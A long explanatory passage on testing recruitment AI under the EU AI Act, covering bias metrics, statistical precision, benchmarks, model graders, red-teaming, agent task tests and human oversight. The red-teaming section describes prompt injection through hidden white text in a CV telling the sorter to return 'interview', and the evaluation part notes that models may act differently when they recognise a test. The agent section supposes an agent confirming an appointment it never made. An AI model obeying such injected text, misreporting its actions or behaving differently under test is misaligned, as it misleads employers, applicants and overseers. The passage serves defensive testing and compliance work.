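The last condition limits how much work the rule saves. Encrypted connections and timely security updates do not show that a model withstands poisoned training data, so a provider would presumably still need to test for AI-specific weaknesses to support its declaration. The rule also does not change the accuracy and robustness requirements, so a sorter that fails on poor scans is still non-compliant even if it is hard to hack.

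Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Act's high-risk rules for recruitment systems start nine days earlier. A provider that launches a recruitment system during those nine days would apparently have to demonstrate cybersecurity directly under Article 15 of the AI Act. A system offered purely as a web service may not benefit from Article 12, because it may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product.

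### Selection rates and error rates

Article 10(2)(f) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. But a provider can hardly tell whether a bias in the data matters without looking at how the trained system treats different groups.

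For each group, a tester can calculate:

- selection rate = applicants invited / all applicants;
- false rejection rate = suitable applicants rejected / all suitable applicants;
- false invitation rate = unsuitable applicants invited / all unsuitable applicants.

The tester then compares the groups by subtracting or dividing their rates. In the following example, two groups of 1,000 applicants contain different numbers of suitable people.

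| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 150 |
| Suitable and invited | 270 | 135 |
| Unsuitable and invited | 70 | 85 |
| Selection rate | 34% | 22% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False invitation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Suitable people among those invited | 79% | 61% |

The sorter's error rates are equal across the groups, but its selection rate for group B is only 65% of its rate for group A. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, but the AI Act sets no such figure.

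The sorter could not satisfy both measures here without making far more mistakes. To raise group B's selection rate to 34%, it would have to invite another 120 people, of whom at most 15 would be suitable. The last row shows a further conflict. If p is the share of suitable applicants, r the false rejection rate and a the false invitation rate, the share of suitable people among those invited is

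p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

If r and a are the same for both groups but p differs, the result also differs unless a is zero. An invitation is then a less reliable sign of suitability in group B. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equation of this kind to show that an imperfect system cannot satisfy all these conditions when the groups' underlying rates differ.

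For the sorter, the false rejection rate is probably the best main measure, because it counts the people the system harms. But it is reliable only if someone correctly judged who was suitable. If recruiters undervalued group B, some of its 850 "unsuitable" members were suitable, and the equal error rates hide this. The selection rate does not depend on that judgement, so a provider should calculate it too and investigate any large gap between groups. EU equality law is another reason to do so, because an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be illegal unless the employer can justify it.

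### How precise a comparison can be

A comparison of two groups needs more cases than a single error rate, because chance affects both sides. With n people in each group and error rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With 400 people in each group and error rates near 10%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 4.2 percentage points. If the sorter wrongly rejects 32 of 400 suitable men (8%) and 48 of 400 suitable women (12%), the measured difference is 4 points. The true difference could be anywhere from just below zero to about 8 points, so the test neither proves discrimination nor rules out a serious gap.

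Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,900 suitable people in each group. If one applicant in five is suitable, recruiters would have to judge about 34,600 applications per group, more than the sorter handles in a year. The margin is somewhat smaller when error rates are lower, but at a rate near 3%, it is still 2.4 points with 400 people per group, which is large compared with the rate.

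Providers should therefore set the largest acceptable difference in advance and pass the system only if the upper end of the margin of error is below it. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to test very few people. Under a 3-point limit, the sorter would fail even if it rejected exactly 40 suitable people in each group of 400, and the company would need more data.

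For small groups, such as women over 55 with a disability, even a large random sample will contain too few people for a comparison. The paired CVs in the test plan help, but they differ in only one visible sign. They cannot replace real applications, which may also differ between groups in career path or wording.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider needs sensitive data to compare error rates by ethnic origin, religion or disability, and Article 4a allows it to use such data only exceptionally. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so a provider can compare error rates by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

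The European Parliament and Council replaced an exception in Article 10(5) with a broader one in Article 4a. Only providers of high-risk systems could use the old exception. Deployers may now use the new one too, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could check whether its recruiters overrule the sorter more often for one ethnic group than for another, and the chatbot's provider could check whether blind applicants get worse answers. Article 4a does not require these checks.

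Anyone who uses the data to correct bias must meet the same strict conditions as providers of high-risk systems. They must limit access to the data, pseudonymise it, keep it from other parties and record why it was necessary. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions complicate testing. The ban on access by other parties may prevent an outside company from testing for discrimination, since it is unclear whether the ban covers a tester who works under the provider's instructions on the provider's computers. Testing with pairs of invented CVs avoids this problem because they contain no real person's health data. The deletion requirement makes it harder to check whether the bias has returned after the provider updates the sorter. The provider may have to ask a new group of applicants for their data,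 and those who agree may not be typical.

Providers can already rely on Article 4a, although the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. The legislators wanted providers to be able to look for bias while they prepare for those duties.

### What recent audits of hiring models found

Audits of language models in recruitment have found scoring differences that favour different groups. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. With a fixed cut-off for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

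Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate seemed to be enough in simple tests of CV screening. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. By contrast, the models that Keita and colleagues tested gave higher salary estimates for the male versions of CVs.

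The sorter's provider therefore has to test the complete system, with the same instructions and job descriptions its customers will use, to find out which group its product disadvantages. It cannot infer this from general results about language models.

Both of these 2025 audits changed identities on CVs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) instead used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare several language models with a specialised model from Eightfold, a recruitment software company. For racial groups, the lowest selection rate was 95.7% of the highest with Eightfold's model, and 80.9% or less with the language models. Eightfold's model also predicted outcomes more accurately, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. The researchers work for Eightfold, so after the sepsis case a buyer would have good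 reason to ask for an outside test.

### How much to test in each system

Graded by severity, like the earlier test plan, these tests might look like this for the three recruitment systems:

| | Sorter | Chatbot | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged inputs | 500 suitable applicants at four scan qualities, with a limit for each | 200 questions about deadlines with typing mistakes | None |
| Unfamiliar data | Five employers kept out of training; a new test for each new occupation | Questions about the newest vacancies | A yearly sample of recent messages |
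| Attacks | All five weaknesses, with outside specialists | Access to other people's data and changes to deadlines | The supplier's routine checks |
| Unequal errors | False rejection and selection rates by group, with limits set in advance | Wrong deadlines in each language offered | None |

The spam filter probably faces more attackers than the other two systems combined, because spammers constantly change their messages. It still gets the lightest tests, because a successful attack only puts an unwanted message in a recruiter's mailbox. If the company later used the filter on a mailbox that receives applications, a wrongly blocked message could make someone miss out on a job, and the tests in the last column would no longer be enough.

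## Testing systems built on large language models

The sorter, the chatbot and the spam filter all run on one licensed language model, which its developer has probably tested at length. The software company still has to test all three products, because a good result for the model does not guarantee a good result for every product built on it. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, across many possible uses, while a system test checks whether one product is safe and accurate enough for its purpose.

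The results differ because of what the company adds to the model. In the sorter, the additions include instructions, the job description, the program that turns a PDF into text, and the screen that shows recruiters the decision. A model that does well in a law exam may reject parents who took leave if the instructions tell it to prefer "uninterrupted experience". Conversely, if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, that is a serious finding about the model, but it hardly matters in the spam filter, which can only return "spam" or "not spam".

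The Act has rules for both models and the systems built on them. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) conclude from the Act's recitals that when a model becomes part of a high-risk system, the rules for the model still apply alongside the rules for the system.

### What the model's developer must do

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for the authorities that includes evaluation results. A separate version for companies that build on the model must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this second version and does not mention evaluation results, so the sorter's provider may never see them. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

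A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that this is the case once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition). A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about

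6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would be above. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate one below it. The threshold has no effect on the sorter's risk class.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

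### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk and expressly excludes AI systems. Signatories evaluate their models throughout the life cycle and will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk.

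Signatories must also try hard to bring out a model's full capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they can give the model tools or more computing time and training, and the effort must match the abilities of people who might misuse it. A model that fails a biology task from memory might succeed with a search engine. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, signatories must minimise deception by the model during evaluation.

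Independent outside evaluators must normally take part in testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it could not find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. Adequate access can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify how much access is adequate in a given case, and in practice outside evaluators often have limited access and little time.

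The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For companies that follow the Code, the Commission intends to focus on whether they keep to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Other companies must demonstrate compliance another way.

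The European Parliament and Council also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If the developer of the licensed model sold its own CV sorter, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority supervises the software company's sorter, even though both might contain the same model.

### Methods for testing language models

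Testers can use each of the following methods on a model or on a finished product.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions with known answers | The share of correct answers |
| Repeated sampling | The same input, many times | How often each output occurs |
| Prompt variation | The same task in different words | How many results change |
| Language model as grader | An output and written marking criteria | A verdict or score |
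| Red-teaming | A goal for the attacker, a time limit and access to the system | Successful attacks that others can repeat |
| Task test for agents | A task, tools and a copy of the working environment | The final state and a log of every action |

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but their questions may have little to do with the risk being tested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assign 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks to the 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. A question could belong to several categories.

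| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Presenting false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |

Even where a risk has many questions, the benchmarks cover it less well than the count suggests. Most of the questions in the first row come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. These are counted because a wrong answer is a false statement, but getting an exam question wrong is different from making things up in the way that worries regulators. One specialised benchmark supplies about 96% of the questions on bias.

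The study by Prandi and colleagues shows that general benchmarks do not cover the most severe risks, but it does not show that developers leave these risks untested. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of programming and mathematics, and their six benchmarks include no specialist test of dangerous capabilities. Their survey of developers' reports shows that OpenAI and Anthropic had used such a test for biology.

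Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. The company testing the chatbot can avoid this problem by writing questions about vacancies that employers advertised after the model's release. Such questions also resemble the chatbot's work more closely than exam questions do.

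### Repeated sampling

A single answer is weak evidence when a model can answer differently the next time. If a model succeeds in a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chances over k attempts are:

- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- success every time: pᵏ.

Model evaluators often need to know how likely a model is to succeed at least once in several attempts, because somebody planning an attack may need only one success. A model that solves a dangerous biology task in 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Developers call this probability pass@5, and the Future of Life Institute found such figures in reports on biological and chemical risks.

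For most products, the second figure matters more. If the chatbot answers a question about documents correctly 90% of the time, five applicants who ask that question will all get the right answer only 59% of the time. A provider that reported "correct in at least one of five attempts" would give a score of 99.999%, which would make this chatbot look almost perfect.

Repeated sampling shows how stable the answers to a given question are, but it does not extend the test to new questions.

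### Prompt variation

Testers can vary what users write or what the company writes. Chen and Xiao varied the users' text by rewording CVs. Karvonen and Marks made realistic additions to the company's instructions, which exposed differences between groups that simpler tests had missed.

Suppose the company writes five versions of the sorter's instructions that it considers equivalent and runs each on the same 500 suitable applicants. The sorter wrongly rejects 9, 10, 10, 12 and 18 of them. These error rates range from 1.8% to 3.6%, so a harmless-looking edit might take the sorter over its 3% limit. The company should therefore store the instructions like program code and treat every edit as a change to the product.

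It should also choose one version before the final test, rather than report the best of the five results. Prompt variation fails when a new wording changes the task. "Select suitable applicants" and "select the most suitable applicants" look similar, but the second could justify rejecting many qualified people.

### Language models as graders

People cannot read all the answers that a large test produces, so testers often use a second language model to grade them. The NAAIMES (2026) guide to automated evaluations cites scale and consistency as the advantages of automatic grading. The grader receives the question, the chatbot's answer and written criteria. Because the grader is also a learned model, testers have to check its grades against human judgement.

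Plain agreement is a poor measure for this. Suppose recruiters read 500 of the chatbot's answers and find 10 wrong. A grader that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time without finding a single mistake. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. For the grader that approves everything, both are 0.98 and κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

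Prandi and colleagues tested three models as graders on 597 benchmark questions that experts had sorted into the Code's categories. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.75 for capabilities and 0.74 to 0.82 for tendencies, which researchers usually call substantial agreement or better. But even the best grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 24% of the capabilities that the experts had identified, and 22% of those it reported were wrong. These error rates also make the small counts in the benchmark study uncertain, since a few errors could change a total of 17 considerably.

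Grader errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of correct answers. It will then reject

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

of all answers, nearly three times the true rate, and only about a third of the answers it rejects will be wrong. If the company knows the grader's two error rates, it can work backwards:

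true rate = (rejected share − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02).

Those error rates are estimates too, and a small mistake in the 2% would badly distort the result. For deadlines, ordinary code can check the date in the chatbot's answer against the vacancy database more reliably than any grader. For open-ended answers, the company could have people review everything the grader rejects and a random sample of what it approves. The sample is necessary because the grader may miss the same errors the chatbot makes, especially if both use the same model.

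### Red-teaming

Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so attackers can put their own instructions in the data. Testers call this prompt injection. For example, an applicant might use white letters on a white page to instruct the sorter to return "interview". Recruiters would not see the instruction, but the PDF converter could pass it to the model.

The company could insert 20 versions of such a line into each of 50 unsuitable applications and count how many of the 1,000 decisions change from "reject" to "interview". It should also rerun the original applications as a control. A line that works in 45 of the 50 applications is a more urgent problem than one that works in 3. If ordinary code removed invisible text before the application reached the model, the company could test that code conventionally, but an attacker might then write the line in visible text.

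Guldimann and colleagues use collections of handwritten attacks, including attempts to make a model abandon its task or reveal its instructions. Testers can use these collections to compare models under equal conditions. But a developer can train a model to withstand published attacks without making it resistant to new ones, so these collections cannot replace a person who adapts each attempt to the model's last reply.

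The purpose of the test determines which safeguards the tester leaves on. A model evaluator may remove them to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A tester of the sorter should attack the product as customers will receive it, including the limit on applications per person. In both cases, the number of successful attacks is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use.

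### Task tests for agents that use tools

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools. If the company lets the chatbot reschedule interviews and withdraw applications, its mistakes can remove applicants from consideration as well as mislead them.

A tester could make a copy of the recruitment database with invented applicants and send the agent this request: "I can't come on Tuesday. Is Thursday possible?" The test passes if all of these are true at the end:

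- the applicant has an interview on Thursday at a time that was free;
- the Tuesday appointment no longer exists;
- no other record has changed;
- the agent's message matches what it did.

The tester needs the log of actions as well as the final state of the database. An agent might confirm the new appointment without making it, and a tester who read only the message would not notice. The agent might also tell the applicant who else had an interview on Thursday, which would not show up in the database.

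Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-step task correctly only 82% of the time. Completion and harm need separate figures, because an agent that refused every request would never withdraw the wrong application but would also complete no tasks. The company might require the agent to complete 95% of tasks and make no unauthorised changes in 1,000 tests.

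These tests are unreliable when the copy differs from the real environment. The invented applicants may be more polite than real ones, or the copied calendar may never be busy. Many testers also use a language model to simulate the applicant, and its messages can stray from the request in its instructions. Someone then has to read the failed conversations to find out which of the two models caused the failure.

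A restriction in ordinary code can make part of the testing easier. If the database accepts changes only to the logged-in applicant's record, the agent cannot withdraw someone else's application, whatever the model does. The agent could still withdraw that applicant's own application by mistake, so the company might also require applicants to press a confirmation button.

### Turning the Act into benchmark scores

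Guldimann and colleagues made an early attempt to translate the whole Act into tests for language models. Their framework, COMPL-AI, divides six principles from the Act's recitals into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of these requirements to benchmarks. For example, the test for the duty to disclose that a user is talking to a machine uses 74 questions, some of them misleading, and measures how often the model denies being human.

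ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI tested 12 models in 2024 using their *COMPL-AI* framework. Overall scores ranged only from 0.72 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 (Mistral-7B) to 0.83 (GPT-4 Turbo). No model scored above 0.68 for fairness and non-discrimination. These models are now out of date, but the framework is still in use. It offers 23 benchmarks, with more to come, and a public ranking of models.

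Some scores reflected the tests more than the models. Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data, because the available benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. Every model scored 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark. Guldimann and colleagues calculate overall scores as simple averages, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. Averaging conflicts with risk-based testing, because a good score for avoiding toxic language can offset poor robustness, whatever the product is for.

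COMPL-AI also tests the model in isolation. The company might instruct its chatbot to write as "Anna from the recruitment team", and the chatbot could then deny being a machine even if the model never did so when tested alone. The fairness tests cover estimates of people's income and recommendations to users, not the selection of applicants. Guldimann and colleagues state that their software is not an official audit and that its results have no legal force.

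The French bank BNP Paribas has built a dashboard on this framework for employees who approve AI systems but do not write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes the problem the dashboard was meant to solve. In one review, somebody asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and an engineer had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers behind the score. If five of the ten were correct, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but the score alone does not show that range.

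They ran four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) through five of the requirements. The dashboard combines four of the scores into a "Trust Factor", and the models scored between 58.9 and 67.0 out of 100. But two of the four scores were the same for every model. The privacy test examined 230 artificial bank documents instead of the model, and the robustness test used a simple substitute check because the software running the models did not supply the probabilities it needed. Together, these two scores contributed 34.6 points to every model's total, more than half of each. The dashboard marks the substitute check and lets users open each score, but someone who looked only at the total would not see these details.

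Quériaux and colleagues also tested whether people could find facts about a finished evaluation. Ten employees answered 27 of 60 questions correctly from the raw files, then 42 of 60 similar questions with the dashboard. They always used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and nine of the ten were AI researchers rather than compliance staff. They did worse with the dashboard on one type of question, which asked how many benchmarks had been run. Only three could count them, compared with seven using the raw files, and a reviewer needs this number to judge test coverage.

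Other software assesses a company's paperwork or its answers to a questionnaire. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 such tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) and warn that they may create a false sense of compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well language models judge compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Even a tool that assessed documents perfectly could not establish that the sorter treats applicants correctly, because it would have only the provider's written account of the tests.

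### When the model belongs to another company

The maker of a product often cannot examine the model inside it. Guldimann and colleagues could not run some of their benchmarks on closed models because the suppliers' interfaces did not allow it, and they had no access to the training data of most models. The CV sorter's provider faces the same limits. It can count wrongful rejections, but it may be unable to find out whether the test questions were in the model's training data or why the model rejects a certain kind of CV.

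The provider often cannot keep the model fixed, because a supplier may change it without changing the product name, or withdraw the version that the provider tested. Each test report should therefore record the exact version, the settings and the instructions, and the contract should give the provider enough notice to retest before a change. With an open-weight model, the provider can keep its own copy, but it has to run and secure the model itself.

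The amended Article 25 deals with this dependence in two paragraphs, of which paragraph 4 applies to the sorter. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The paragraph does not list failure modes or test access separately, so the provider should insist that the contract cover both. A small software company may have little bargaining power with a large model developer, but it can cite the legal duty to reach an agreement.

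Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no such written agreement, but this exception does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight language model is therefore not exempt, even though thousands of companies may download the model without contacting the developer. It is unclear whether a standard licence could count as the written agreement.

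Paragraph 2 is more specific, but it helps only those who become the provider of somebody else's system, such as an employer that reconfigures the applicants' chatbot to score people's answers. The software company must disclose known failure modes, give access for testing and, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance. For example, it must tell the employer if it knows that the chatbot confuses vacancies with similar titles.

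The software company can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk use, so cautious companies have a reason to do so in every contract. An employer who ignored such a clause would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the software company's help with the tests.

The European Parliament and Council made breaches of both paragraphs subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. Article 25 belongs to the postponed high-risk rules, so suppliers of recruitment systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Before then, a provider that wants to test its sorter has to negotiate for access without this legal backing.

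## Testing with people, in real conditions and after release

A sorter that passes every test in the provider's office can still fail at the employer's, where recruiters decide how to use its output. They may trust it so much that they stop checking rejections, work around it by, for example, retyping an unreadable scan as a list of keywords, or use it on people it was not designed for.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel office then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The vendor's test results cover none of this. (Schnurr's paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

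### Can recruiters catch the sorter's mistakes?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

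Conventional tests can show whether the override button works. Only a test with people can show whether a recruiter notices that there is something to override. The provider could run one like this:

1. Choose 50 applications on which experienced recruiters agree, including ten suitable applicants whom the sorter rejected.
2. Divide 40 other recruiters at random into two groups of 20.
3. Give both groups the same applications and the same time, but show the sorter's decisions to only one group.
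4. Count how many of the ten suitable applicants each recruiter invites, and how many unsuitable people.

A test of whether recruiters catch wrongful rejections works better with the sorter's real mistakes than with correct decisions that a tester has reversed, because a reversed decision may look absurd and be easy to spot. The number of unsuitable people a recruiter invites also matters, because a recruiter who invited everybody would catch every wrongful rejection.

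Suppose recruiters who work without the sorter's decisions invite the ten applicants in 160 of 200 cases (80%), and recruiters who see those decisions invite them in 100 of 200 (50%). Without the first group for comparison, the provider could not tell whether the 50% was due to the sorter's influence or to difficult applications. The 200 cases in each group are not independent, because some recruiters are more careful than others. If the correlation within each recruiter's decisions is 0.2, each group's cases are equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error on the difference of 30 percentage points is about 15 points either way.

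Even 50% is probably too optimistic, because one application in five in this test is a planted error, which keeps people alert. In real use, if the sorter wrongly rejects 2% of 4,000 suitable applicants a year, or 80 people, only about one rejection in 200 is a mistake. Recruiters also have to open a rejected application to notice a mistake. If they open one in ten and recognise half of the mistakes they see, they will catch 4 of the 80 wrongful rejections.

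The employer could measure this in everyday work by adding five invented applications a month to the recruiters' queue, each with a wrongful rejection attached. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirmed half of the false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm a quarter of the false matches. If they always made the same mistakes, the second person would catch no false matches that the first had missed. A test should therefore measure the pair's combined performance as well as each person's.

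### What experiments have found

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI system. People who had no advice, or advice without racial bias, chose candidates from all groups equally often. When the advice favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by it, so a warning in the sorter's manual about automation bias may not achieve much.

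Experience gives people some protection against being misled by an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 40 suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

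A provider can use the same experiment to improve its product. It could compare the current screen with one on which recruiters record their own decision before they see the sorter's. If the second screen raised the share of mistakes caught from 50% to 70%, the provider would have evidence for adopting it. The provider should also measure how much longer recruiters take on each application, because people under pressure may skip the extra step.

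### Trying the system on real applicants

Laboratory studies can't reproduce a recruiter's full working week. Article 60 lets providers test a high-risk system in real conditions for a limited time before they sell it. The main steps are:

1. **Plan.** The provider writes a testing plan that sets out the aims, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products.
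2. **Approval.** The authority must approve the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, they count as approved, unless national law does not provide for tacit approval.
3. **Registration.** The provider registers the test in an EU database. The public cannot see the entry unless the provider agrees.
4. **Agreement with the employer.** The two companies set out their roles in writing, and qualified people from both must oversee the test.
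5. **Consent.** Participants must give informed consent freely. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and may ask the provider to delete their data.
6. **Time limit.** The test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
7. **Reversibility.** People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions effectively.

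The provider must also report serious incidents, and it is liable for any damage under the ordinary rules. A test does not count as selling the system or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions, but it could if the provider skips one, such as asking for consent.

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications during a four-month trial of the sorter and 1,400 applicants consent to take part. Those who refuse may differ from the rest, and some who agree may fear that refusing would harm their chances. The employer could reduce that fear by hiding the names of those who refused from recruiters.

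Reversing a rejection is useless once someone else has the job, so a person has to reread the rejected applications before the employer fills the vacancy. Rereading about 1,120 applications at five minutes each would take about 93 hours. A separate team should do this, because recruiters who know they will reread everything may behave differently from those who rely on the sorter.

About 280 of the 1,400 applicants would be suitable, too few to measure the error rate precisely. If the sorter's true rate of wrongly rejecting suitable applicants were 2%, the trial would have only about a one in five chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3%. The trial is more useful for finding out how often recruiters open rejected applications, what they misunderstand and which applications they keep away from the sorter.

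### What changed in 2026

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. Existing rules on testing those products still apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extended provisions.

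The amendment also added Article 60a for products covered by Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member States may allow real-world tests of AI in these products if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it. The provider must agree a testing plan with the responsible authority, so the authority's silence for 30 days does not count as approval.

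Most of the conditions in Article 60 carry over, including consent and the time limit, but reversibility does not, presumably because some actions, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be undone. Consent is also difficult to apply on public roads. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, and it is unclear whether that includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car.

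### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative system and advises the provider on the law. The authority and the provider agree on a plan, which can include laboratory tests, real-world tests or both, whereas under Article 60 the authority mainly approves and inspects a test that the provider runs. If the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

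Every Member State must have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Small and medium-sized companies have priority and take part free of charge unless there are exceptional costs, according to the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026), a Norwegian summary page.

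Sandbox participants can get written proof of what they did and an exit report with the results. Authorities and notified bodies must take these documents into account favourably, which may speed up the conformity assessment. But leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption of compliance, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, so a provider whose sorter did well in a sandbox would still need its own test file.

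Authorities choose participants partly by how novel the system is and how much others could learn from the case. A CV sorter with an untested method of human oversight would have a better chance of getting a place than an ordinary one.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but under the amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

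Employers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

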